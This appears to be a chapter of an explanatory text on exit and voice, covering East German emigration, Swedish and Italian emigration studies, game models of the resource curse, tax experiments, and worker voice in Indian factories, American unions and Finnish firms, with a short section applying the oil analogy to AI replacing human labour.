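This account may also explain why the emigration of 1984 did not set off marches. People left quietly that year, and a neighbour might find out only when a flat stood empty. In 1989 West German television, which most East Germans could watch, showed refugees crossing the Hungarian border and celebrating on the other side. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under governments like East Germany's. The families camped in the Prague embassy fit that description,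 because they were trying to leave together and in public, which made their departure a protest as well.

The departures also provoked people who did not want to leave. In early September some demonstrators in Leipzig chanted "We want out", and a Berlin newspaper reported that those who wanted to leave and those who wanted reform had separated during the march. The second group soon adopted the slogan "We're staying here". Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 told him that it could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". The slogan expressed loyalty in Hirschman's original sense, but it also threatened a government that had for years dealt with its critics by letting them leave.

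It is hard to tell how much the departures contributed to the protests, because other things changed at the same time. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that his troops would not rescue unpopular governments, and Poland had held a partly free election in June. This news would have made both fleeing and marching seem less dangerous, so the two could have grown together even if neither caused the other.

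Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim looked for firmer evidence in a 2003 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, which compared emigration and protest across East Germany's counties. They found that the relationship followed an upside-down U. Up to a point, counties that had lost more people had more protest, but where losses were very heavy protest was weaker again. A simple formula with this shape is

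protest = a × E − b × E²

where E is the share of people who have left, and a and b are positive numbers. When E is small the first term dominates, so each departure adds to protest. Protest peaks when E reaches a/2b, and further departures reduce it. In the invented town, the first term stands for what people learn from the departures and the second for the marchers the town loses.

The pattern is worth taking seriously because it fits both accounts of exit, but the county figures have limits. They do not record whether marchers knew anyone who had left. Many people travelled to Leipzig to march, so some protesters there had seen people leave from a different county. Protest may also have caused emigration, for example by convincing people that trouble was coming. And if people learned about the exodus mainly from television, the news reached almost every county at once, so comparing counties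 would miss much of its effect. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, nevertheless went on to argue that mass exit gave protesters a focal point, a common event around which they could gather without having planned it.

### Emigration from Sweden and Italy

East Germany was unusual because few countries have such a similar but richer neighbour. Sweden is a more ordinary case, and its emigration was slower. About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. Karadja and Prawitz (2018), in *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, found that the places that lost the most people had stronger labour movements, whereas we would expect weaker ones if emigration only relieved pressure for change at home.

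A plain comparison of places with high and low emigration would prove little, because people may have left some places because of harsh employers or bad local government, which also affect politics. The researchers therefore needed something that made people emigrate but had no other influence on politics, which economists call an instrument. They used the frosts that ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867. Frost alone would not do, since a ruined harvest might change local politics directly, and neither would living near a port. But frost should have pushed more people abroad where the journey to the ship was short, and nearly all emigrants sailed from Gothenburg or Malmö. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

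emigration = γ × (number of frost shocks × nearness to port) + the separate effects of frost and nearness + other local characteristics

A frost shock was a month in the growing season with unusually many freezing nights for that place. Suppose there are four villages, two near Gothenburg and two far away, and frost hits one in each pair. The method measures how much more emigration frost caused near the port than far from it, and then whether politics also changed more there. Early emigrants sent home letters and prepaid tickets, so a bad spring in 1867 could still affect how many people left decades later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the combined measure raised total emigration by 14 per cent. Frosts outside the growing season, which did not harm crops, had no clear effect.

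Municipalities that lost more people because of this had higher membership in unions and the Social Democratic Party from 1900 onwards, and more of their workers joined the general strike of 1909. They also had higher turnout and a larger vote share for the left in the elections of 1911 to 1921. Their local governments spent more per person on welfare, even before Sweden became fully democratic in 1919. That counts as responsiveness, though the researchers could not rule out causes other than concessions by local elites.

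Per Pettersson-Lidbom, an economist at Stockholm University, disputes the result. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2020), a comment with the same title as the study, he objected that the data leave out about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants. The estimates would be wrong if the records missed more emigrants in some kinds of places than in others. Karadja and Prawitz replied in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"* (2020) that his proposed test contradicted his reasoning about this error, but he was not persuaded. According to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), the published comment found that the results do not hold with different control variables, a different way of calculating statistical uncertainty, or a better measure of emigration. The Swedish study is therefore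 decent evidence that emigration need not weaken protest, but much less reliable evidence that it strengthened protest.

In Italy, emigration seems to have had the opposite effect. Massimo Anelli and Giovanni Peri, whose 2017 study Karadja and Prawitz cite as a contrast to their own, found that emigration during the Great Recession held back political change. They compared municipalities, using the contacts that earlier emigrants had established abroad to predict how many people each would lose. Where more people left, local politicians included fewer young people, women and graduates, and established parties did better in elections.

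The Swedish and Italian emigrants may have differed. Swedish emigrants were younger than the general population but similar in sex and occupation, so the labour movement probably did not lose an unusual share of its future members. Karadja and Prawitz also checked whether membership rates rose only because people who would never have joined had left, and the effect remained even when they assumed that no emigrant would have joined. In Italy, the loss of young people and graduates from local politics suggests that some of those who left would have stood for office or voted for change. A school has the same problem when the people best at complaining leave first, and this probably explains much of the difference between the two countries.

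Whether people could see others leaving helps to distinguish East Germany in 1984 from East Germany in 1989, but it explains less about the difference between Sweden and Italy, because neither Swedes nor Italians had to leave in secret. Timing may matter more. The Swedish results appear thirty years or more after the first wave of emigration, when those who stayed had had a generation to organize, whereas the Italian study covers only a few years. Emigration could plausibly weaken a town's political life at first and strengthen it later.

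The other likely difference is whether people who stayed could use emigration as a threat. Swedish employers could sack, evict and blacklist union members, and many workers could not vote. A worker with a cousin in Minnesota had somewhere to go if he lost his job, so joining a union was less risky for him. Unions understood this, and those in Stockholm taught members English and helped them emigrate. In 1906 more than a hundred workers left the town of Ljusne after its main employer, who owned every building there, sacked and threatened Social Democrats. Newspapers across the country reported it, and the owner's reputation suffered badly. When the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers.

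Landowners took the threat seriously too, because they needed labour. Parliament discussed helping poor farmers to buy land so that they would stay, and in 1904 the minister of agriculture openly debated whether the plots should be small enough that their owners would still have to work for someone else. Emigration also seems to have raised wages. An Italian employer in a recession had plenty of unemployed people to choose from, and so had much less to fear from a worker who talked of moving to London.

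East Germany's government needed its workers, and by October 1989 any of them could credibly threaten to leave. But it had little to offer that would make them stay. Swedish employers could persuade some workers to stay by paying more or tolerating a union. East Germans wanted the freedom to travel, and far more of them left once the government granted it.

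## Oil revenue, taxes and a ruler's need for citizens

A government that lives on oil has less reason to keep its citizens working and investing than one that lives on taxes, because the oil keeps flowing whether or not they are content. The "political resource curse" is political scientists' term for the idea that revenue from oil, copper and similar resources goes together with authoritarian rule. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) explained the curse with a game between a citizen and her government. The game also shows when leaving or complaining has any effect on a ruler.

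### The game

Before the game begins, the government has taken something from the citizen, for example by raising her taxes. What it took is worth 1 to each of them. Unlike Hirschman's railway managers, the government did this on purpose, so it learns nothing new from a complaint.

The citizen has three choices. She can leave, which gives her E. Leaving can mean emigrating, moving her savings abroad, working less or voting for another party. She can stay and keep quiet, which Clark and colleagues call loyalty and which gives her 0. She can also use voice, which costs her c in effort, money or danger. The government then either gives the benefit back or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. The government values keeping her at L, which stands for her future taxes, investment or political support.

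| How the game ends | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and keeps quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks up and gets the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She speaks up, the government ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks up, the government ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Each player thinks ahead, so we solve the game from its last move. By then c has been subtracted from the citizen's payoff whatever she does, so she leaves only if E is above 0, which is what makes her threat to exit credible. One move earlier, the government predicts whether she will leave if it ignores her. If she will stay, it can keep both the benefit and the citizen, so it ignores her however much it values her. If she will leave, it has to choose between the benefit, worth 1, and the citizen, worth L. It gives way only if L is above 1, in which case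 Clark and colleagues call the government dependent on her.

The table works through three cases in which complaining costs 0.2.

| E | L | If ignored, she would | The government would | So she | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | leave | give way | speaks up | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | leave | ignore her | leaves | 0.3 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.5 | stay | ignore her | keeps quiet | 0 | 2.5 |

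In the first case, the citizen complains because she knows it will work. In the second, the government would rather keep the benefit than keep her, so complaining would only reduce her payoff from 0.3 to 0.1. In the third, the government needs her as much as in the first, but she has nowhere better to go. The government does best in this third case because it keeps both the benefit and the citizen.

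Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave by judging how well voice might work. Clark and colleagues think he had this backwards, since in their game voice works only because the citizen might leave. But a good exit option does not guarantee that voice will work, as the second case shows, and a very good one can discourage people from using it. If E were 0.9 and L were 1.5, the government would give way to a complaint, but the citizen would leave anyway because complaining would bring only 0.8. Clark and colleagues see this in wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but pay for a private one instead.

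### Influence that nobody sees

A government that will have to return a benefit gains nothing by taking it. Clark and colleagues therefore added an opening move in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. In the first case, the government gets a payoff of 1.5 if it leaves the citizen alone and 1.5 minus whatever trouble her protest causes if it takes the benefit, so it leaves her alone. It takes the benefit in the second case, where taking gives it 1 and refraining gives it 0.7, and in the third, where taking gives it 2.5 and refraining gives it 1.5.

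The citizen with the most power therefore never has to complain. Clark and colleagues give the example of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family who reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "to be, not to be seen". In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa explains that Swedish governments, including Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew the family could take its money abroad.

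Influence of this kind is hard to prove. A Swedish government might have kept those taxes low because it thought investment created jobs, whoever owned the shares. A researcher who counted petitions and marches would find none from either the Wallenbergs or the trapped citizen in the third case, even though the Wallenbergs keep the benefit and the citizen loses it. We also can't tell from people's silence whether a government needs them. East Germany's rulers, for example, looked secure until Hungary opened its border.

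When both sides have full information, nobody in the game complains in vain. People do in real life, and Clark and colleagues explain this by uncertainty. Suppose the citizen in the first two cases does not know whether L is 1.5 or 0.7. Speaking up gives her 0.8 if the government is dependent and 0.1 if it is not, while leaving gives her 0.3 either way. She should speak up if she thinks the chance that it is dependent is above two in seven, so she will sometimes complain in vain.

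Uncertainty can also protect citizens who have no way out. If the government cannot tell whether a protester would leave, those who cannot leave can protest too and hope to be mistaken for those who can. With L at 1.5, the government should give way if it thinks the protester is more than two-thirds likely to leave. Citizens who are bluffing therefore have good reason to hide that they cannot leave.

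### Oil and foreign aid

Clark and colleagues apply the same reasoning to taxes. Suppose a merchant earns 100 a year and the government raises her tax from 20 to 50 per cent. If she can move her business within a year, the government collects 50 once and then nothing. If it restores the old rate, it collects 20 every year. It will restore the rate if it values a payment next year at 60 per cent or more of the same payment today. The general condition is

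δ ≥ 1 − (low tax rate ÷ high tax rate)

where δ is the value the government puts on next year's money relative to this year's. A landowner earning the same 100 cannot move her fields, so the government can tax her at 50 per cent indefinitely.

This helps explain why rulers have shared power as economies developed. In seventeenth-century England, wealth shifted from great landowners to wool producers, merchants and financiers, whose assets the crown found difficult to count and tax. Monarchs who needed money for wars had to bargain with them. But rulers can bargain with people who can move their wealth without becoming democratic. Between 1876 and 1929, Mexican governments looked after industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, and preyed on the rest of the population.

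A ruler who depends on merchants might later find another source of money, and would then have no reason to keep his promises to them. Merchants who foresee this may refuse to invest. A parliament that can block new taxes reassures them, because it will still have that power when the ruler needs the merchants less. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why a ruler would accept lasting limits on his power instead of just treating the merchants well for the moment.

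Oil lowers L because a ruler with plenty of oil revenue loses little when a merchant leaves, so he has less reason to listen to her or to accept a parliament. He can also afford low taxes and generous spending, which give people less to protest about. In this account, the effect depends on the share of revenue that comes from oil, because a country can produce a lot of oil and still rely mainly on taxes.

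The effect of oil also depends on when the revenue arrives. In Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States, large resource revenues arrived long after democratic institutions were established, and voters could oversee how governments spent them. Clark and colleagues therefore expect oil to keep dictatorships in place but not to turn established democracies into dictatorships.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the curse, arguing in a 2011 article that followed countries over long periods that natural resources do not cause authoritarian rule. Clark and colleagues count that article among the studies that measured dependence on resource revenue, so the difference between having oil and depending on it cannot explain the disagreement. The game gives a reason to expect a curse but is not evidence that one occurred.

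Foreign aid also makes a government less dependent on its taxpayers, but more dependent on its donors. In the game's terms, the donor takes the citizen's place and can demand reforms if it is really willing to stop paying. During the Cold War, donors often could not make that threat believable because they needed the recipient as an ally. Researchers have found that aid was associated with democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it. The reforms tend to be shallow, as we would expect from a ruler who answers to the donor and not to his own people. Aid has encouraged governments to legalize opposition parties, but these parties remain weak, and reforms tend to stop or reverse when the money is interrupted.

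### Organized citizens and rival elites

The game has one citizen in it, or a group that already acts as one. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, gave citizens an earlier decision about whether to organize. A policy divides a total of 1 between citizens and their leaders. If the citizens are not organized, the leaders offer them only as much as they could get by leaving. If they organize, they bargain, and the two sides split equally whatever they gain by staying together. In symbols, organized citizens receive

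x = (1 + q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) ÷ 2

where q<sub>C</sub> is what citizens would get by leaving and q<sub>L</sub> is what leaders would have left if they went.

Suppose q<sub>L</sub> is 0.2 and organizing costs the citizens 0.2. If leaving is worth 0.1 to them, they get 0.1 without organizing and 0.45 with it, or 0.25 after the cost, so they organize. If leaving is worth 0.5, they get 0.5 without organizing and 0.65 with it, or 0.45 after the cost, so they don't. A better exit option gets organized citizens more but makes citizens less likely to organize. Hirschman's fear that easy exit would weaken voice and Clark and colleagues' claim that exit gives voice its force can therefore both be right, the first when citizens decide whether to organize and the second once they have.

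The citizens with the better exit option still end up with more, 0.5 against 0.25, although they never organize. In Gehlbach's model, leaders always have reason to make organizing harder, but they do not always want to stop people leaving, because citizens who cannot leave will accept less but are also more likely to organize.

A ruler who needs his citizens' support may still favour another group if he needs its support more. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, extended an earlier version of Clark and colleagues' game to include an elite that competes with ordinary citizens. The ruler can satisfy the elite with private favours, such as monopolies and public jobs, or satisfy citizens with public goods, such as schools and the rule of law, but he cannot do both. Suppose both groups could credibly leave, and the ruler values the citizens' support at 1.5 and the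 elite's at 2. He would satisfy the citizens if they were the only group, but with the elite present he satisfies the elite instead.

Wiens used the model to ask whether countries can escape the resource curse through reform. A ruler who lives on oil revenue and answers to nobody has no reason to open the government's oil accounts to public scrutiny, as many have proposed, so the institutions that allow the curse also prevent their own reform. Countries that constrained their rulers before the oil money arrived can keep those constraints. Wiens thought prescriptions for other countries must focus on making rulers less reliant on oil.

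### When nobody can leave

*Taking Voice Seriously* objects that such models leave out how people come to organize, and this applies to both games. Clark and colleagues assume that citizens either have no trouble acting together or have already overcome whatever made it difficult. Gehlbach assumes that citizens will organize whenever they would gain from it.

Schoppa uses an example from the political scientist Luis Medina to show how being trapped can make people organize. A dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Every household needs water, and none can escape the increase on its own. Each is therefore more willing to protest, and once a few do, others see that enough people might join for the protest to succeed. People who rarely move also get to know their neighbours, which makes organizing easier. If some households could afford a private well, fewer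 would protest.

Schoppa also rejects the assumption that rulers know everything they need to. The dictator does not know how high he can raise the price before people revolt. He might double it, watch for signs that people are organizing and stop raising it when they appear, so an early protest could change the policy long before it threatened his rule. Rulers and citizens may also have some common interests. A king who taxes farmers so heavily that they eat their seed corn will collect nothing the next year. David Stasavage and a co-author found that early rulers were more likely to set up councils, which gave them information about what farmers could pay, where they had trouble judging this themselves.

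Schoppa combines the two accounts and expects governments to respond most when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible. In between, leaving is too hard for most people to threaten, but enough people can leave to weaken any campaign. He proposed this pattern without testing it and called for experiments. The British experiment with family doctors does not support the pattern, though participants had no chance to organize.

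The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish what one person can do from what a group can do. A single household cannot refuse to buy water, so its E is below 0. Ten thousand households might refuse to pay their bills or bring the government down, which Clark and colleagues would count as withdrawing loyalty. Organizing can give a group a credible threat that no member had alone. Schoppa explains how the group gets that threat, and the game describes how the government responds to it.

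One assumption in the game may make trapped people look weaker than they are. Clark and colleagues leave the damage from protest out of the government's decision because the government has already suffered it by the time it decides whether to give way. That is true of a march that is over by evening, but not of a strike or an occupation that continues until the government concedes. In the third case, the government gets 2.5 by ignoring the citizen and 1.5 by giving way. If further disruption reduced its payoff from ignoring her by more than 1, it would give way, even though she would never leave.

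### Do taxpayers demand more?

If rulers who need taxes have to bargain for them, people who are taxed should ask for something in return. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* tests this in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most people had never paid a formal tax. In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central ran the city's first general property tax campaign in randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 356, which together had more than 27,000 properties. Collectors there went from door to door, registered owners and asked them to pay on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and almost none did.

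The share who paid was 11.6 per cent in the taxed neighbourhoods and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Weigel then looked at who attended town hall meetings with officials or dropped an anonymous assessment of the government into a box downtown. Taking part cost people roughly a day's household income in transport and lost time. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to take part, an increase of 31 per cent. Weigel measured this an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was wearing off.

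Many speakers at the meetings treated their taxes as something to bargain with. One resident complained that erosion threatened the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked, "so why should we pay?" People who had been registered but had not paid were especially likely to take part, as we would expect if they were withholding payment to get something in return. But some who had paid also came, and they could no longer threaten to withhold that year's tax. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that the government had more revenue and wasted less of it, so some may have come because they thought it could now afford to help.

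ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, points out that the result concerns people's first encounter with the tax collector. They might stop attending meetings once they are used to paying, and a study of property tax reform in Sierra Leone was designed to test whether they do.

In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) compared taxes with windfalls, which are revenues from oil and other outside sources that a government receives without taxing residents. Her experiment involved 1,863 adults from 93 villages in Blora, an Indonesian district rich in oil and gas, in the months before its 2010 election. Some people, chosen at random, paid a pretend tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The rest paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls.

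The tax exercise raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by about 5 percentage points. It also raised by about 6 points the share who used a postcard campaign to tell the district's leader they were dissatisfied. It did not make people more willing to take part in politics overall. A pretend tax is a mild treatment, so a real tax may have larger effects, but people may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

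Paler also gave some people, again at random, facts about how the district spent its money. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 points. People in the windfall group cared just as much about misused money as people in the tax group. This counts against the idea that citizens of oil states don't mind waste because the money was never theirs. They may know less about it because they haven't been taxed. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records that researchers who re-ran Paler's analysis on her data reproduced seven of eight claims. This checks her calculations, but not whether people elsewhere would react the same way.

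In survey experiments in Ghana and Uganda, published in 2019, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues told people about government money from taxes, oil or aid and measured their willingness to hold the government to account. People were about as willing to do so when the money came from oil or aid as when it came from taxes. The results may differ from those in Kananga because collectors there demanded money at the door, while the surveys only described taxes. This evidence suggests that being asked to pay can prompt people to speak up, but that people who live on oil revenue still care how governments spend it.

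### Do rulers give more?

None of these experiments measured whether governments gave people what they asked for. In Kananga the government held the meetings, received the assessments and continued to collect the tax in later years, but attendance at a meeting does not show that the government built a drain or repaired a road. Even after the campaign, property tax made up just under 5 per cent of the province's revenue, so a threat not to pay it would have put limited pressure on the government.

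The game is mainly about this second step. Oil lowers L, which describes the government, and the citizen falls silent because she expects the government to ignore her. She may still want good schools just as much. If so, asking people what they want will reveal little about the resource curse, and researchers have to look at what governments do with different kinds of money.

In a 2017 study, Lucie Gadenne compared how Brazilian towns used tax revenue and grants. A national programme helped towns to collect their own taxes, and they joined it at different times, so she could compare spending before and after. Towns spent some of the extra tax revenue on more and better school buildings. Extra grants from higher levels of government had no such effect, although towns were equally free to spend them. Luis Martínez later found a similar contrast in Colombia, where additional property tax revenue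 improved local services more than additional oil royalties did.

Both results fit the view that governments spend tax money more carefully than other revenue, but neither shows that fear of taxpayers was the reason. A town that has learned to collect taxes may also have become better at building schools. Oil revenue rises and falls with the world oil price, and a mayor who cannot count on the money next year may sensibly not hire teachers with it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether governments spent most carefully where residents could most easily withhold payment.

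### If AI does the work

Two publications from 2025 argue that AI could weaken people's influence in general, as oil revenue weakens the influence of taxpayers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues write that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation. If AI systems replace that participation, people could lose their influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the comparison with oil explicit, and expect that governments and companies with access to AI labour will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, as rulers with oil revenue have.

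If software can replace a worker, L is lower in the game, because the government loses little tax revenue and her employer loses little output when she leaves. AI could also lower E, because a worker has nowhere to go if no other employer wants her. Strikes are weaker if the work continues without the strikers. Schoppa's argument is only partly reassuring here, since people with no way out may well organize, but they still need a way to hurt a government or employer that refuses their demands.

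Oil and AI differ in several ways, some of which make AI look worse. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to guard the wells, staff the ministries and put down revolts, and they can desert him. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that AI systems could do this work too. If AI could, a ruler could become independent of nearly everyone, which no amount of oil has made possible.

Other differences are more encouraging. Oil money often goes straight to the state, while AI income goes first to companies, which a government has to tax. The state would therefore still depend on somebody, but Wiens's model suggests that the companies would act as the elite and the public would have to compete with them for the government's attention. AI is also easier to share than an oilfield. Someone who can use it to start a business may become more valuable to others and better able to leave a bad employer. Drago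 and Laine themselves propose spreading AI widely for this reason, along with strengthening democratic institutions.

Norway is perhaps the best reason to doubt that the curse would reach established democracies. Its government still needed votes after it began to live partly on oil revenue, because citizens could already remove it from office. If having democracy first matters as much as Clark and colleagues and Wiens think, countries that are democracies before AI does most of the work should fare better than countries that are not. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections may themselves weaken as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. Norway's experience doesn't test that claim, since oil never replaced its workers, journalists or civil servants.

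Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with a growing share of human work consisting of directing and supervising it. If they are right, employers and governments will still need people, though for different tasks. Their argument is weakest on supervision, because people will keep that work only as long as AI systems cannot do it more cheaply or employers have another reason to want a person in charge.

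Nobody can yet test these claims, because no state depends on AI labour for its revenue. But if they are even partly right, the merchants were right to want a parliament before their ruler found other money. While employers and governments still need people's work, those people can bargain for votes, ownership or legal rights that will outlast that need, and they will have much less to bargain with afterwards.

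## Factory workers: being heard, quitting and bargaining power

Workers at Shahi Exports, India's largest exporter of ready-made clothes, expected their pay to rise by about $23 a month in June 2016, but it rose by only about $6. The state of Karnataka sets a minimum wage for garment workers and adjusts it every year for inflation, and Shahi rarely raises pay by more than the law requires. In 2014 the minimum had gone up by 35 per cent. Workers who had been there for that rise, or who worked on the same production line as people who had, were especially disappointed in 2016.

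*Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2022) tested whether asking workers at Shahi what they thought of their jobs would make fewer of them quit. The workers had few ways to complain, but they could leave, and about 18 per cent of those in the study did so within five months.

### Fewer quits without a better job

In May, before the rise, the researchers had arranged for about 2,000 workers in 12 factories to be asked what pay they expected and what they could earn elsewhere. Of the 1,871 workers in the final sample, 916 were in a group chosen at random for a second survey after the rise. Interviewers from outside the company asked this group how satisfied they were with their pay, job and supervisor, and whether they found it hard to ask for help. The interviewers promised confidentiality and explained that Shahi wanted to know how its workers felt.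 More than half were dissatisfied with their pay.

Workers in the survey group were about 20 per cent less likely to quit over the following months. By the end of November their quit rate was 2.8 percentage points lower, so about 25 fewer people had left. An extra $30 a month in salary was associated with a similar difference in quitting.

The survey mattered most to the workers whose hopes had been furthest from the truth. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

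quit rate with the survey ÷ quit rate without it = exp(0.046 − 0.13 × D)

where D is the gap between expected and actual pay, in tens of dollars a month. For a worker who was $17 short, the average, the ratio is 0.84, so she was 16 per cent less likely to quit. For one who was $40 short it is 0.62, a reduction of 38 per cent. For a worker who got exactly what she expected, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Absence followed a similar pattern. Among workers outside the survey group, the more disappointed ones missed more days, and from August the survey cancelled that difference.

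Shahi's managers did not see even a summary of the answers until the researchers had finished collecting data on quits and attendance, so they could not have kept workers by acting on what the survey found. The surveyed workers also received neither more promotions nor larger raises than the others. They may have stayed because they liked being asked, expected improvements, or credited the survey with changes that would have happened anyway. Whatever the reason, the survey eased their discontent without making Shahi any more responsive.

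These workers would gain from waiting only if something then improved, as was true of the patients in the family doctor experiment whose practice promised to do better. The study ended too early to show whether anything did, but Shahi's costs suggest it could have been tempted to change nothing. The survey cost $3,517, including lost working time, and saved about $7,200 in recruitment and training. Paying the same 916 workers the $17 a month they had hoped for would have cost about $78,000 over five months.

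The 20 per cent figure is less secure than the stronger effect on the most disappointed workers, which holds with or without adjusting for workers' characteristics, mainly how long they had been at the company. Without those adjustments, the 20 per cent figure shrinks and loses statistical significance, even though random assignment should make them nearly unnecessary. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance.

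A related experiment suggests that a complaint channel can keep workers from quitting even if they never use it. In *Sotto Voce* (2021), Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues gave workers a way to contact their employer anonymously by mobile phone. Quits were 10 per cent lower and absence 5 per cent lower among workers offered it, though only 5 per cent of them reported ever using it. If users were otherwise as likely to quit as other workers, keeping all of them would have cut quits by only about 5 per cent. So unless the users were the workers most likely to quit, some non-users must have stayed because they knew they could complain.

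### Unions as collective voice

The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued that American unions give workers a more substantial voice by letting them tell an employer what is wrong without having to quit. Economists had mostly studied unions' other role, as monopolies that push up wages.

A worker who complains alone takes a risk, because her supervisor can give her worse tasks or harass her until she leaves. If she asks for something that everyone on the floor would enjoy, such as better ventilation, she bears all the risk for a small part of the gain. Many American companies tried to address these problems in the 1920s with "employee representation" plans that involved no independent union. Freeman (1980), in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market*, explained that many of these plans failed because workers feared retaliation and could not affect decisions.

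Unions also change whose wishes an employer hears about. An employer can learn from quits what would keep the workers who are close to leaving, often young people with little invested in the job. A woman of 55 with a pension to protect may hate her supervisor's favouritism just as much, but she will not quit over it, so her employer won't learn of her complaint from the quit figures.

Suppose a factory has 100 workers, and a fair grievance procedure would cost $400 a month to run. Ten workers are about to leave and value the procedure at $1 a month each. The other 90 are settled and value it at $8 each. The employer could introduce the procedure and cut everyone's pay by $1 a month without pushing any of the ten to leave, but that would save him only $100, so he doesn't introduce it. Yet the workers together value the procedure at $730 a month. A union that adds up its members' wishes, or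 follows those of its typical member, would bargain for it.

This is the reverse of the problem Hirschman saw in public schools, where the people with the most to say left first. In a factory, those people may stay, and without a union the employer can ignore them because they won't leave. A union can in turn neglect the ten workers who are about to leave. They would be worse off if it gave up $5 a month in pay for the procedure.

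Grievance procedures were the clearest difference between union and non-union workplaces. Freeman reported that 99 per cent of major American union contracts provided one, and 95 per cent provided for arbitration, in which an outsider settles a dispute the two sides cannot. Among non-union firms in one survey, 30 per cent had a formal procedure and 11 per cent allowed outside arbitration. Unlike a satisfaction survey, an arbitrator can make a manager reverse a decision. Freeman also interviewed ten large non-union firms with grievance systems, and nine said they had set them up partly to make workers less interested in unions.

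Even a grievance with no chance of success reduces quitting, because the worker stays to wait for the result. If people stay ten years on average, about 10 per cent leave each year. If a grievance makes each of them stay another six months, the rate falls to about 9.5 per cent, although nothing at work has improved. If unions reduce quitting, they may therefore do so partly in the same way as the survey at Shahi.

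### Did higher pay keep union members?

Freeman compared union and non-union workers in several large American surveys. Among older men followed from 1969 to 1971, union workers had been with their employer for 17.4 years on average and others for 13.2. In those two years, 1 per cent of the union workers quit, compared with 7 per cent of the others. A broader survey, run from Michigan, covered 1968 to 1974 and included women and younger men. Each year, 5.8 per cent of its union workers quit, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

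Freeman found that the higher pay in union jobs explains little of why union members quit less often. He compared members and non-members who had the same pay and were also alike in age, schooling, occupation, industry and local job prospects. In the Michigan survey, the gap in annual quits between the two groups did not shrink, and was nearly 4 percentage points. Higher pay reduced quitting there only slightly. He estimated that a union pay advantage of 20 per cent would have had about a tenth of the effect of union membership itself.

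That comparison could still understate the importance of pay. A well-paid worker is often someone whom other employers would also pay well, which gives her more reason to leave. Since the surveys did not record what other employers would have offered, her high pay would look less effective at keeping her than it really was. Freeman estimated the missing offers from the wages of men who changed jobs, and corrected the effect of pay with the formula

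corrected effect = measured effect ÷ (1 − b)

where b measures how closely pay in the next job followed pay in the last one. Among the older men b was 0.32, which raised the effect of pay on length of service from 2.41 to 3.54. A similar correction raised the union effect from about 3.0 years to 3.4. So pay mattered more than it first seemed, but the union effect did not turn out to be pay in disguise.

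Freeman also considered whether union members quit less because steadier people end up in union jobs. When he compared men who had been with their employers for equally long, the union effect on quitting shrank only slightly. This is good evidence that something about unions besides wages keeps people in their jobs, though he could not randomly assign union membership the way the researchers in India randomly assigned their survey.

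It is harder to say that voice was the reason. Unions negotiate rules on seniority and discipline, and they can strike, so their members have bargaining power as well as a voice. Freeman admitted that he could not cleanly separate voice from everything else unions do. If managers listened because they feared a strike, a union that could only talk would have achieved much less.

### Representation without a vote in Finland

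A Finnish law that took effect in 1991 gave workers a chance to talk to senior managers but very little power to overrule them. Workers in firms with at least 150 employees gained the right to send representatives to a board, a management team or an advisory council. Most representatives joined management teams, where almost none could vote. In a 2020 survey of 111 representatives, fewer than one in five thought they could influence wages and fewer than one in twenty thought they could influence company strategy, and one complained that "everything comes already decided".

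In *Voice at Work* (2024), Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149. Both groups faced the same economy, but the law applied mainly to the larger firms. They measured how much each group changed after 1991 and took the difference between those changes as the effect of the law.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|
| Workers moving to another employer each year | 0.7 percentage points lower, not distinguishable from zero |
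| Workers leaving for no job each year | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Labour productivity | About 7 per cent higher |
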